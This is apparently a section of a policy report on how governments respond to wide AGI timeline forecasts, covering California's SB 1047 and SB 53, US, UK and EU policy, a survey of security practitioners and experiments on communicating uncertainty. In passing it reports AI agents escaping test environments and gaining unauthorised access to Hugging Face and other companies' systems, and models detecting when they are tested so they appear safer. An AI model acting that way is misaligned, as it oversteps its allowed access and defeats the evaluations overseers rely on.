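Sarma and colleagues respond to these objections by sorting policies by how much they depend on timelines. Robust measures are worth taking whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. They include technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent measures make sense only if transformative AI arrives within a certain period. For example, strict safety requirements in the near future make sense if it comes soon,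 and a wait-and-see approach to unemployment makes sense if it comes late. Sarma and colleagues want governments to adopt the robust measures and to be open about which timelines the other measures depend on, so that they can reconsider those measures as evidence arrives.

Even policies that respond to events may need early preparation. Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait for signs of job losses before expanding support for workers, but setting up the systems to deliver it takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government could therefore postpone the decision to pay higher unemployment benefits while it builds the systems to pay them.

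Ord adds that a wide range is also a reason to keep working on slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late reduces the expected value of writing one by only about a fifth. The same reasoning applies to a testing institute or a new field of research. Ord recommends that governments prepare for early arrival more than the probabilities alone justify, because they are least ready for it. However, he doesn't want everyone to act as if only the next few years mattered.

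Sorting policies this way does not settle the most disputed decisions. Licences for developers, restrictions on releasing models and pauses in development all depend on timelines to some degree, and Sarma and colleagues offer no rule for how probable an early date must be before a government adopts one of these policies. A pause does not meet the definition of a robust policy, because if AI would not have been dangerous for another forty years, pausing today would do much more harm than good. Supporters might still call a pause robust on the grounds that it would help however fast AI was advancing.

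The label also does not determine how much a government should spend. A government could reasonably want fifty AI experts whatever the forecasts, but five thousand only if it expected AGI soon. Sarma and colleagues say that security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than building testing facilities too early. That argument is persuasive for testing facilities, but it does not follow that a government should assume the same dates when it decides whether to ban a product.

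Robust measures also may not prevent any harm by themselves. A testing institute can discover that a model is dangerous, but someone still needs the authority to act on the finding. Early preparation can, however, shorten the lead time of later rules. If the government in the worked example had already hired its experts and drafted the legislation, it might be able to put the rule in force in six months instead of two years. With the wide range, the loss needed to justify adopting the rule immediately would then rise from about 660 to about 1,450, so the government would have a stronger case for first spending a year finding out whether the rule was necessary.

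## How governments have responded to wide forecast ranges

Miles Brundage, a researcher who once worked on AI policy at OpenAI, now thinks most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. His example is COVID-19, which arrived after years of warnings about pandemic preparedness. He previously argued that forecasting AI wasn't necessarily the best use of people's time, because many of the right policies hardly depended on the exact timeline.

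If Brundage is right, a wide forecast range can delay even measures that do not depend on it, because officials feel no hurry. Governments in California, Washington, London and Brussels have rejected or postponed AI rules since 2024. They have more often cited immature safety science, unfinished technical standards or competition with other countries than doubt about when AGI will arrive, which they have seldom given as a reason.

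### California's veto and the law that followed

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and ensure the models could be shut down. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticized the bill in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, writing that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill relied on guidance from industry and from NIST, the federal standards agency, that did not yet exist. Developers also had no standard test for whether a model could cause the "critical harm" for which the bill would hold them liable. Lofgren asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

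Lofgren did not mention timelines in her letter. She was mainly unsure what would help, and that kind of doubt best justifies postponing a particular rule. Casper and his co-authors set her words "current evidence suggests otherwise" beside older statements about tobacco and climate change. Her claim was narrower than that comparison suggests, because it concerned only whether the risks of openly released models justified the bill's rules on liability and kill switches. She supported it with a recent federal report that had recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

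She also complained that the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring real ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that NIST itself listed chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as a concern. He added that California's legislature usually considers bills one at a time, so a bill on catastrophic harm did not displace bills on other problems.

Eight House Democrats from California then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August to oppose the bill (Roll Call, 2024). Four days later, after the legislature had amended it, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that it still lacked an "evidentiary basis". They also objected that AI was a matter for the federal government, that open-model developers would leave California, and that the United States could lose its lead over China. But they supported the bill's whistleblower protections,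 public reporting duties and plan for publicly funded computing research.

Business groups used some of the same arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal work. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated model development instead of misuse, an objection that does not depend on how much is known about the risks. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

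Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the bill's scope. It covered models based on their cost and the computing power used to train them, regardless of whether anyone used them for risky purposes. He feared that the law would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He rejected waiting for a catastrophe and said that California might well need its own rules if Congress did not act. But he wanted any solution to draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which was close to asking for a forecast, although he did not say how precise it would have to be.

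Wiener had warned against "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands", according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Newsom agreed with the warning but still vetoed the bill. They disagreed more about which rule to adopt than about whether the state should act early.

Many opponents of the California bill had said that the federal government would regulate AI better. Lofgren repeated this when she welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). The veto soon led to demands that Congress act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). But President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. That June his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, whose forthcoming guidance Newsom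 had cited, and shifted its focus towards standards and innovation. Two years after the veto, there was still no federal framework. Congress had done little to restrain the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The expert report that Newsom requested also left the range of forecasts wide. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there was some evidence for each view. Some experts thought risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months.

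But evidence about the models themselves had grown. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Google had said that within months, a revised version of one of its models might be able to help significantly with major cyberattacks. Researchers had found that models could often detect when they were being tested, so tests might make them look safer than they would be after release. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill but recommended rules that would produce evidence, with thresholds that officials could change as the technology changed.

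Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report critical incidents, protects whistleblowers, and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties. California's technology department must recommend updates every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom wrote that the law would help the state "monitor, evaluate, and respond to" incidents. Nearly all of these provisions are process regulation, and they include several parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had supported.

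Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers models according to the computing power used to train them, although Newsom had criticized this approach in the earlier bill. A crude threshold is easier to accept in a law that mainly requires disclosure. Opposition had also softened, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Because the evidence, the duties and the lobbying all changed between the two bills, nobody can tell from the outcome which change mattered most. But Newsom signed SB 53 even though experts had not agreed on a timeline.

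### Washington after GPT-5

Some officials in Washington have openly relied on a judgement about when AGI will arrive. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it a smaller advance than expected. Within days David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

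The clustering was evidence against forecasts in which one company pulls far ahead. It was much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because companies can be level while all advancing quickly. Both advisers also wanted American companies to sell more of their AI technology abroad, and such sales are easier to defend if AGI is far away. This is a reason to check their reading of GPT-5 against other evidence, though it does not make that reading wrong.

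The episode also shows that a risk in Brundage's approach is that advocates who persuade officials with an early date may lose their support when a new model disappoints, even if a wide forecast range allowed for that result.

A month later, people at a meeting in the US Capitol drew the opposite lesson from the uncertainty. About 80 people attended, including Democratic members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants acknowledged that AGI forecasts had been unreliable, and some warned against basing policy on any single date. But they broadly agreed that "uncertainty itself strengthens the case for early planning", because the dangers could emerge quickly once AI systems became more autonomous.

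The policy options from the meeting included independent government testing, contingency plans and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. All would be useful across a wide range of arrival dates for advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the technology, was a partner in the meeting and paid for the work, so the agreement may not reflect opinion in Congress as a whole.

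In the defence authorization act that Trump signed in December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's work includes studying the likely path of advanced systems, including AGI, and preparing a policy for adopting and controlling them. An administration can doubt that AGI is close and still plan for it without contradicting itself, since a committee costs very little.

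The administration was much less willing to accept binding rules. In the same month, Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued in the order that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation. In its national framework of March 2026, the administration asked Congress to replace many state rules with a single national standard. Competition was therefore one of the administration's stated reasons for avoiding burdensome rules, and it would apply whether AGI were two years away or thirty. A belief that AGI was close might even strengthen it, because the winner would gain more.

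In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share advanced models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord, also voluntary, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the industry to police itself. These arrangements may give officials better evidence, but a company can stop taking part if it finds them inconvenient.

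### Postponement in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later the government had still not introduced the bill, and in September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation. The Guardian has reported two reasons for the delay, neither of which depends on when AGI will arrive. In February 2025 it reported that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in step with the Trump administration, and that June it reported that they wanted a wider bill that would also deal with copyright.

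The British government kept funding the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Such testing is among the preparations that supporters of early action recommend most often. Without legislation, however, the Institute depends on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has used a short AI timeline to argue for a more flexible EU budget. At a budget conference in May 2025, she said that officials negotiating the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026. She added that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next seven-year budget.

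In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and the EU later adopted a delay. The postponed duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers. The Commission explained that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and that many member states had not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules. It also presented the proposal as part of a programme to cut costs and make European companies more competitive.

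Doubt about AGI timelines would have been a poor reason for this delay, because employers already use AI to screen applicants. Unfinished standards are a better reason, because a company cannot easily show that it meets a requirement when nobody has settled how to measure it. Lofgren made the same complaint about SB 1047. The missing standards explain why the EU needed more time, but it also wanted to simplify the rules because of concerns about competitiveness.

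The part of the EU's AI Act most relevant to the AGI debate began to apply in August 2025. It requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The delay to other parts of the Act is therefore poor evidence that governments are waiting for clearer AGI forecasts.

### What national security practitioners expect

Public statements may not reflect what officials privately expect. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security or advise those who do. The respondents answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 16 respondents answered in an interview. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of the respondents had served in the US government or still did, with a median of ten years'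 service. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked in the Department of Defense.

The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" (artificial superintelligence) systems as significantly surpassing humans in all domains.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 80% of respondents expected them by 2035 |
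| When will ASI-like systems follow? | Median 2038; twenty respondents answered "never" |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
| Will there be reliable warning signs before AGI? | 39% confident, 5% very confident, 39% sceptical |
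| What are the biggest gaps in defences against AI threats? | Speed of response (59%), laws and regulations (48%), coordination with companies (38%) |

These practitioners expected AGI far sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median was 2050. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the survey's timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, but they cite only the AI Futures Project, which is among the groups with the earliest dates, and the Metaculus question on weakly general AI, which concerns a much easier milestone. They omit the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast, which is surprising because two of the report's four authors work there.

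How the Institute for Security and Technology recruited its respondents may explain part of the difference. It used professional networks and asked some respondents to suggest others, so people already concerned about AI were probably more likely to take part. All were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute supported this project too. The results are good evidence that many experienced security officials take early dates seriously, but they cannot show what a typical official thinks.

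Some of the publicity overstated respondents' confidence. At the launch, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said they were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, as Mauro reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their median estimate was 33%. The question was also ambiguous, since one person might count a test agent that briefly escapes onto the internet and another only a lasting takeover.

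The survey's foreword also says that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That majority was 61% of only 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample. Of those who answered the question about acceptable risk, 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

The written answers better show how officials respond to a wide range. Many respondents thought that the national security community underestimated how fast AI was advancing. One wrote of their colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Respondents also said that no framework existed for turning a warning sign into a decision. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants governments to wait and watch, because officials would have to notice the danger and then respond quickly. Respondents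 were evenly split on whether officials would notice the danger, and they named speed as the greatest weakness in the response.

Several respondents rejected the question. One did not think that AGI and superintelligence were "useful constructs to inform policy", and another thought the military could improve its use of AI without taking a view on whether AGI was likely. Setting the question aside is sensible for many purchasing and training decisions. It works less well for deciding whether to restrict the development of more capable systems, because that decision depends on what those systems will be able to do.

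### Whether incidents or forecasts moved policy

The survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. News of the break-in therefore did not influence the respondents' early timelines or sense of urgency. Within weeks of the disclosure, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Ten House members from both parties later urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

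On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. His office named incidents at three companies, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face and four other services, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and a Meta model had hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that British lawmakers were also considering a ban.

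The incidents probably moved policy in the autumn of 2026, judging by the timing and the politicians' own explanations. No new AGI forecast produced a comparable reaction in Congress. This fits Brundage's account well, because a probability seldom makes a danger feel as urgent as an attack on a real company does.

The incidents explain only part of the government response. California passed SB 53 and the EU passed the AI Act before any of them, and Trump's order on sharing models came a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders had also called for a pause before September, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), so the incidents gave him better evidence for a view he already held. Politicians also had an election in November and a presidential campaign to prepare for, and the Los Angeles Times describes possible presidential candidates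 hurrying to publish AI plans.

Forecasts also influenced how people interpreted the incidents. An agent's escape from a test environment is a direct reason for stricter rules on how companies isolate and monitor such tests. It is a reason to ban superintelligence only if you expect future systems to escape in the same way and do much more damage. Sanders made that connection by quoting a warning from more than 1,000 AI company employees that capabilities might rapidly outrun people's ability to control them. A legislator who rejects that prediction could accept every fact about the attack on Hugging Face and still support only the stricter rules for tests.

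Incidents draw attention to the danger that has just occurred, so legislators who use them to guide policy may neglect one that has not. The 2026 incidents caused limited damage and so served as early warnings, but a government that acts only after an incident is relying on the first one being small.

### Banning something without an agreed definition

The bill to ban artificial superintelligence defines the term in two parts, although there is no agreed definition and critics ask how a court could enforce a ban. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, the first part covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including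 by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The first part is much broader than the word "superintelligence" or Sanders's own description, "an artificial mind smarter than any human", suggests. It covers systems that only match people, so the bill would ban AGI and might even ban a product already on the market. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Brockman had a commercial reason to say so, just as Trump's advisers had policy reasons to say the opposite about GPT-5, but a prosecutor could still cite his statement as evidence that Astra meets the definition.

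The second part describes the danger more directly, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. "Undermining" is also vague enough to cover a model that is good at writing propaganda.

Supporters can reply that legislatures often leave the details of broad laws to a regulator. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt advanced development until the department had set rules and reviewed models. Leaving details to a regulator is reasonable for licences and tests, but less satisfactory for a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison, because people need to know in advance what they must not build. The summary compares the penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but inspectors can recognise a nuclear weapon by its materials and design.

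Legislators could make a ban more precise by naming the capabilities it covers. Options from the Capitol meeting included the ability to automate AI research or to operate independently for long periods. Evaluators can already measure progress towards both. But participants expected such abilities to appear unevenly, so legislators would still have to decide where on a gradual scale the ban would apply.

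The definition also determines how much the case for the ban depends on timelines. A ban on systems far beyond human ability would have little effect on companies until they came close to building one, so a legislator who expected that in 2060 could vote for it as easily as one who expected it in 2028. Under the broader definition, the ban could take useful products off the market immediately. The pause would also burden companies immediately, so a legislator who thinks dangerous systems are decades away has good reason to reject it while supporting a narrow ban.

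## How ranges and probabilities affect decisions

A government may receive an AGI forecast as a single year, a range of dates or a probability. Researchers have tested how people respond to such formats in experiments on climate change, public statistics, the weather and AI. One of the climate change experiments tested policymakers, but most of the other experiments tested members of the public or students. Nearly all the experiments recorded what people believed or said they would support, which may differ from what officials do.

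### Climate negotiators and model forecasts

*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) describes interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 climate talks in Paris. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. Assuming that countries would keep their pledges on emissions, the participants gave the probability that warming by 2100 would fall in each of four ranges: below 2 °C, 2 to 3 °C, 3 to 4 °C, and above 4 °C.

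The researchers next showed participants one possible path for emissions and a chart of the warming that 30 climate models projected for it, and asked for the four probabilities again. Every chart had a box covering the central 90% of the projections and a line marking the mean. A third of the participants saw only the box and line. Another third also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and the rest saw a dot for every model.

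About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly and 61% moved toward it, while 18% changed none of their answers. The researchers measured the shift by treating each set of four probabilities as a point and calculating the distance between points. After the policymakers saw the chart, their average distance from the models' forecast fell from 0.41 to 0.32, a drop of only about a fifth. Their second answers were closer to their own first answers than to the models' forecast.

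Policymakers who saw a dot for every model were more likely to move towards the forecast on any given temperature band, by an estimated 0.16, which appears to mean 16 percentage points. Showing dots only for the outlying models made no difference. The advantage of showing every model was not statistically significant on other measures, such as the overall distance from the forecast, and it did not appear at all for warming above 4 °C, the most dangerous outcome.

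Negotiators moved less than the other policymakers. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to depart from their country's negotiating position. Some participants may also have doubted the emissions path, although they were asked to take it as given. In a later version, more than a hundred business students started from similar beliefs but moved further towards the models, and the chart's format made no difference to them. The same chart may therefore affect students and officials differently.

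The policymakers were not obviously wrong to hold back. A box that contains 90% of the models may not have a 90% chance of containing the truth, because all the models could share a mistake. In a preprint, the researchers called adopting the forecast "the rational thing to do" for anyone without special knowledge. In the published version, they accept that participants who knew of controversies over the forecast could reasonably have given more weight to their own views. An official who reads an AGI forecast has more reason to hold back, because no AGI model has a record comparable to that of climate models.

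The experiment also measured beliefs, which do not determine policy. The median participant gave only an 8% chance of warming staying below 2 °C, yet the same conference agreed to keep it well below that level. An official who thinks AGI is decades away will probably not abandon that view after a single briefing. But showing the individual forecasts beside the summary takes almost no effort, and this experiment gives some reason to try it.

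### Trust in ranges and in vague warnings

Forecasters sometimes leave out their uncertainty for fear that the public will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain or of tigers in India. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

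The range did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, but the vague sentence reduced it by three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect. The researchers then tested different versions of a real article about unemployment on 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Those who read that the rate was 3.9% ("between 3.7% and 4.1%") thought the figure less certain than other readers did, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

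All these figures described the present or the past. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) also covers projections. In one experiment, 2,309 people in Britain saw an estimate of daily COVID-19 deaths for either the past week or the coming one. Participants who saw a projection of about 591 deaths a day with a range from 371 to 1,081 trusted the number about as much as those who saw no range. In a separate experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a current hospital admission rate slightly reduced trust.

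The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no range or warning.

| Experiment | What people rated | With a range | With a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments | The figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| | Its source | No significant change | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | The figure | −0.11 | −0.19 |
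| | Its source | No significant change | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | The figure | No significant change | −0.25 |
| | Its source | No significant change | No significant change |

*Paper Summary*, from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of machine-learning researchers, concludes from this work that it is fine to give the public numerical uncertainty, because people become less confident in the number without losing trust in its source. That is a fair summary for official statistics, but it is less certain for AGI forecasts. Unlike a projection of next week's deaths, they don't come from an established method, and readers can't soon check them. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced people's trust in scientists.

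People may also pay little attention to how wide a range is. In one of the online experiments, halving or doubling the stated uncertainty did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the unemployment figure was, although the result was borderline. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people had no context for judging whether the range was large. Dates are easier to judge, since anyone can see that "2027 to 2050" is a wider range than "2035 to 2040", but readers may still need help understanding what the difference means for a decision.

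A range can even increase trust, unless the forecaster adds that some of the uncertainty can't be bounded. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Lauren Howe and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which a national sample of Americans read predictions of sea-level rise. People who saw a best and a worst case alongside the main prediction trusted scientists more than people who saw the prediction alone. The gain disappeared when the text added that nobody could quantify the full effects, because storm surges are unpredictable.

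This is awkward for AGI forecasters, who would usually have to make a similar admission. They can put bounds on a forecast that assumes present trends continue, but not on the chance that a war or a new discovery will break those trends. Leaving out the uncertainty they can't bound might win more trust, but it would mislead the government. The experiment measured the public's attitudes, and officials who use forecasts regularly might react differently.

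### Whether probabilities improve choices

A forecast can be useful without being fully trusted. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested whether people decide better with a probability than with a single figure. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company, deciding each night whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw an estimate of its uncertainty.

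Suppose that salting the roads costs $1,000 and ice on unsalted roads costs $6,000. The manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, because the expected cost of ice is then more than $1,000. If the manager knows only that the forecast low is 1 °C, he or she might decide not to salt. If the forecast also gives a 30% chance of freezing, the expected cost of leaving the roads unsalted is $1,800, so salting is the better choice.

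The students who received uncertainty estimates made better decisions overall, taking precautions more often when these were worthwhile and less often when they were not. They also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, students who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act, and the uncertainty estimates reduced this effect. Officials who have seen one predicted AGI date after another pass may also grow reluctant to act.

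This experiment measured choices rather than opinions, but the students' choices were easier than a legislator's. The students knew what salt and ice would cost and could learn from many nights of results, whereas a legislator has to guess the harm from advanced AI and may face the decision only once. The experiment supports giving decision-makers the probability of the event they need to prepare for, but it does not show how well they would use such a probability for AGI.

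### How the public responds to earlier AI dates

Some advocates expect an early forecast date to create support for action. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in an experiment that UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group received no date.

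Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs to AI, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Combined, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that had not, but their policy preferences were no different.

According to the university's news release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the people who read about 2060, the latest date, were significantly more worried about job loss than those who received no date. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than 2026 or 2030. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test credibility directly.

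Timelines may still influence policy preferences. The forecasts barely changed participants' estimates of when job losses would occur, so most participants may not have believed the date they read. The experiment is therefore good evidence that stating an early date in a short text does not persuade people, but much weaker evidence about what people would want if they believed that transformative AI was two years away.

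The experiment could also have missed small shifts in opinion, which could matter in a close vote. If the four groups were about equal in size, a comparison between two of them would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Three earlier experiments by Zhang, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), had similar results. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. Both projects concerned jobs, however. People whose views on retraining did not change might still want stricter testing of AI models if they heard that dangerous systems were close.

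Answering a survey doesn't commit people to acting, so stated support may exaggerate or understate what they would do. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded both which policies participants said they wanted and whether they signed online petitions. Participants knew little about AI and automation, were widely pessimistic about the effect on jobs, and wanted considerable government action. People can therefore support intervention without a forecast date to prompt them.

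None of these AI experiments studied officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which local officials were optimistic about some uses of AI and pessimistic about others. The surveys did not test how officials would respond to an earlier forecast date. The Paris experiment suggests that officials might keep their existing views, but those policymakers had spent years on climate change. Many officials have thought much less about AGI, so their opinions might be weaker and easier to change.

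### Three ways to misread a forecast range

People often treat the median as the whole forecast. In Forethought's "Broad Timelines", Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, about four years away. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "four years" would understand "between three and five years". But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would take less than one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25.

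The most likely single year can mislead people even more. Kokotajlo's forecast peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. This happens because the forecast has a long tail of later years, which are each unlikely but together outweigh the peak. Ord adds that most people treat a named year as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened. That is his impression rather than an experimental result, though the reaction to GPT-5 in Washington fits it.

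Readers may also pick the end of the range that suits them. Ord's example of ministers choosing their favourite date is hypothetical, but van der Bles and colleagues cite experiments in which something similar happened. Americans' prior beliefs about climate change or gun laws influenced which values they considered likely within a numerical range on those subjects. If a briefing says "2027 to 2050" without indicating which dates are more likely, a legislator can read it as "probably 2050" without contradicting it.

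However, people can emphasize different parts of a forecast without misreading it. Because the consequences would be so serious, one person may stress that transformative AI could arrive within three years, while another says that ten to twenty years is more likely. Ord points out that both statements are true on his own forecast. They disagree about the facts only if one of them denies that the other's date is credible.

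A third mistake is to confuse disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty. In the survey of national security practitioners, the middle half of answers about AI operating outside human control ran from 15% to 75%. This range describes how far apart the respondents were. It does not mean that a typical respondent thought the risk lay somewhere in that range, since each of them may have been quite sure of a single figure.

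Agreement among forecasters can make the future look more predictable than it is. Suppose ten forecasters all give 2040 as their median, but each thinks that AGI could easily arrive in 2030 or 2070. A chart of their medians would show perfect agreement, and an official might plan for 2040, although every forecaster would advise against it. If five forecasters were instead certain of 2030 and five were certain of 2070, the chart would show wide disagreement, and the official could learn a great deal by finding out which group had the better argument. In the first case, more debate among the forecasters would not help much.

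A briefing can prevent this mistake by showing each forecaster's full range on a separate line. The Paris charts showed each model's projection as a dot, without showing how uncertain that projection was.

### From a date to a deadline

A government deciding whether to start on a measure has less use for the median date than for the probability that AI will reach the capability threshold before the measure is ready. Officials can calculate this from a forecast range and the measure's lead time. Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI sounds like ample time to set up a testing institute. His probabilities for earlier dates give a different impression:

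| Time until the measure is ready | Chance that transformative AI comes first |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% |
| 5 years | About 20% |
| About 12 years | 50% |

If the government starts now and takes three years to set up the institute, there is a 10% chance that the institute will open too late. If the government waits two years before starting, the institute will open in five years and the chance rises to about 20%. Legislators can weigh the added risk of about ten percentage points against what they expect to learn in those two years. They could not make that comparison with only a single date, such as "2038", or a range, such as "3 to 100 years".

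The result of the same method depends heavily on which forecast a government uses. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. An official who accepts a 20% risk of being late would have about five years on Ord's forecast but about thirteen on the panel's. The two forecasts describe different milestones, so the official also has to decide which milestone matters for the measure. For a testing institute, the relevant milestone might be a dangerous skill that AI acquires long before AGI.

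Lead times are uncertain too. If the institute is equally likely to take three or five years to open, and that time doesn't depend on how fast AI advances, its chance of opening too late is the average of 10% and 20%, or 15%. Officials can usually estimate lead times better than AGI dates, because they have set up agencies before and know how long hiring and passing a budget take.

Politicians may find a forecast easier to use when it is divided by term of office. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance during the next one. On those figures, a law taking effect in January 2029 would have a 28% chance of being too late, and one taking effect four years later would have a 63% chance. Kokotajlo's team has since moved its dates earlier, so these figures probably understate his current estimates.

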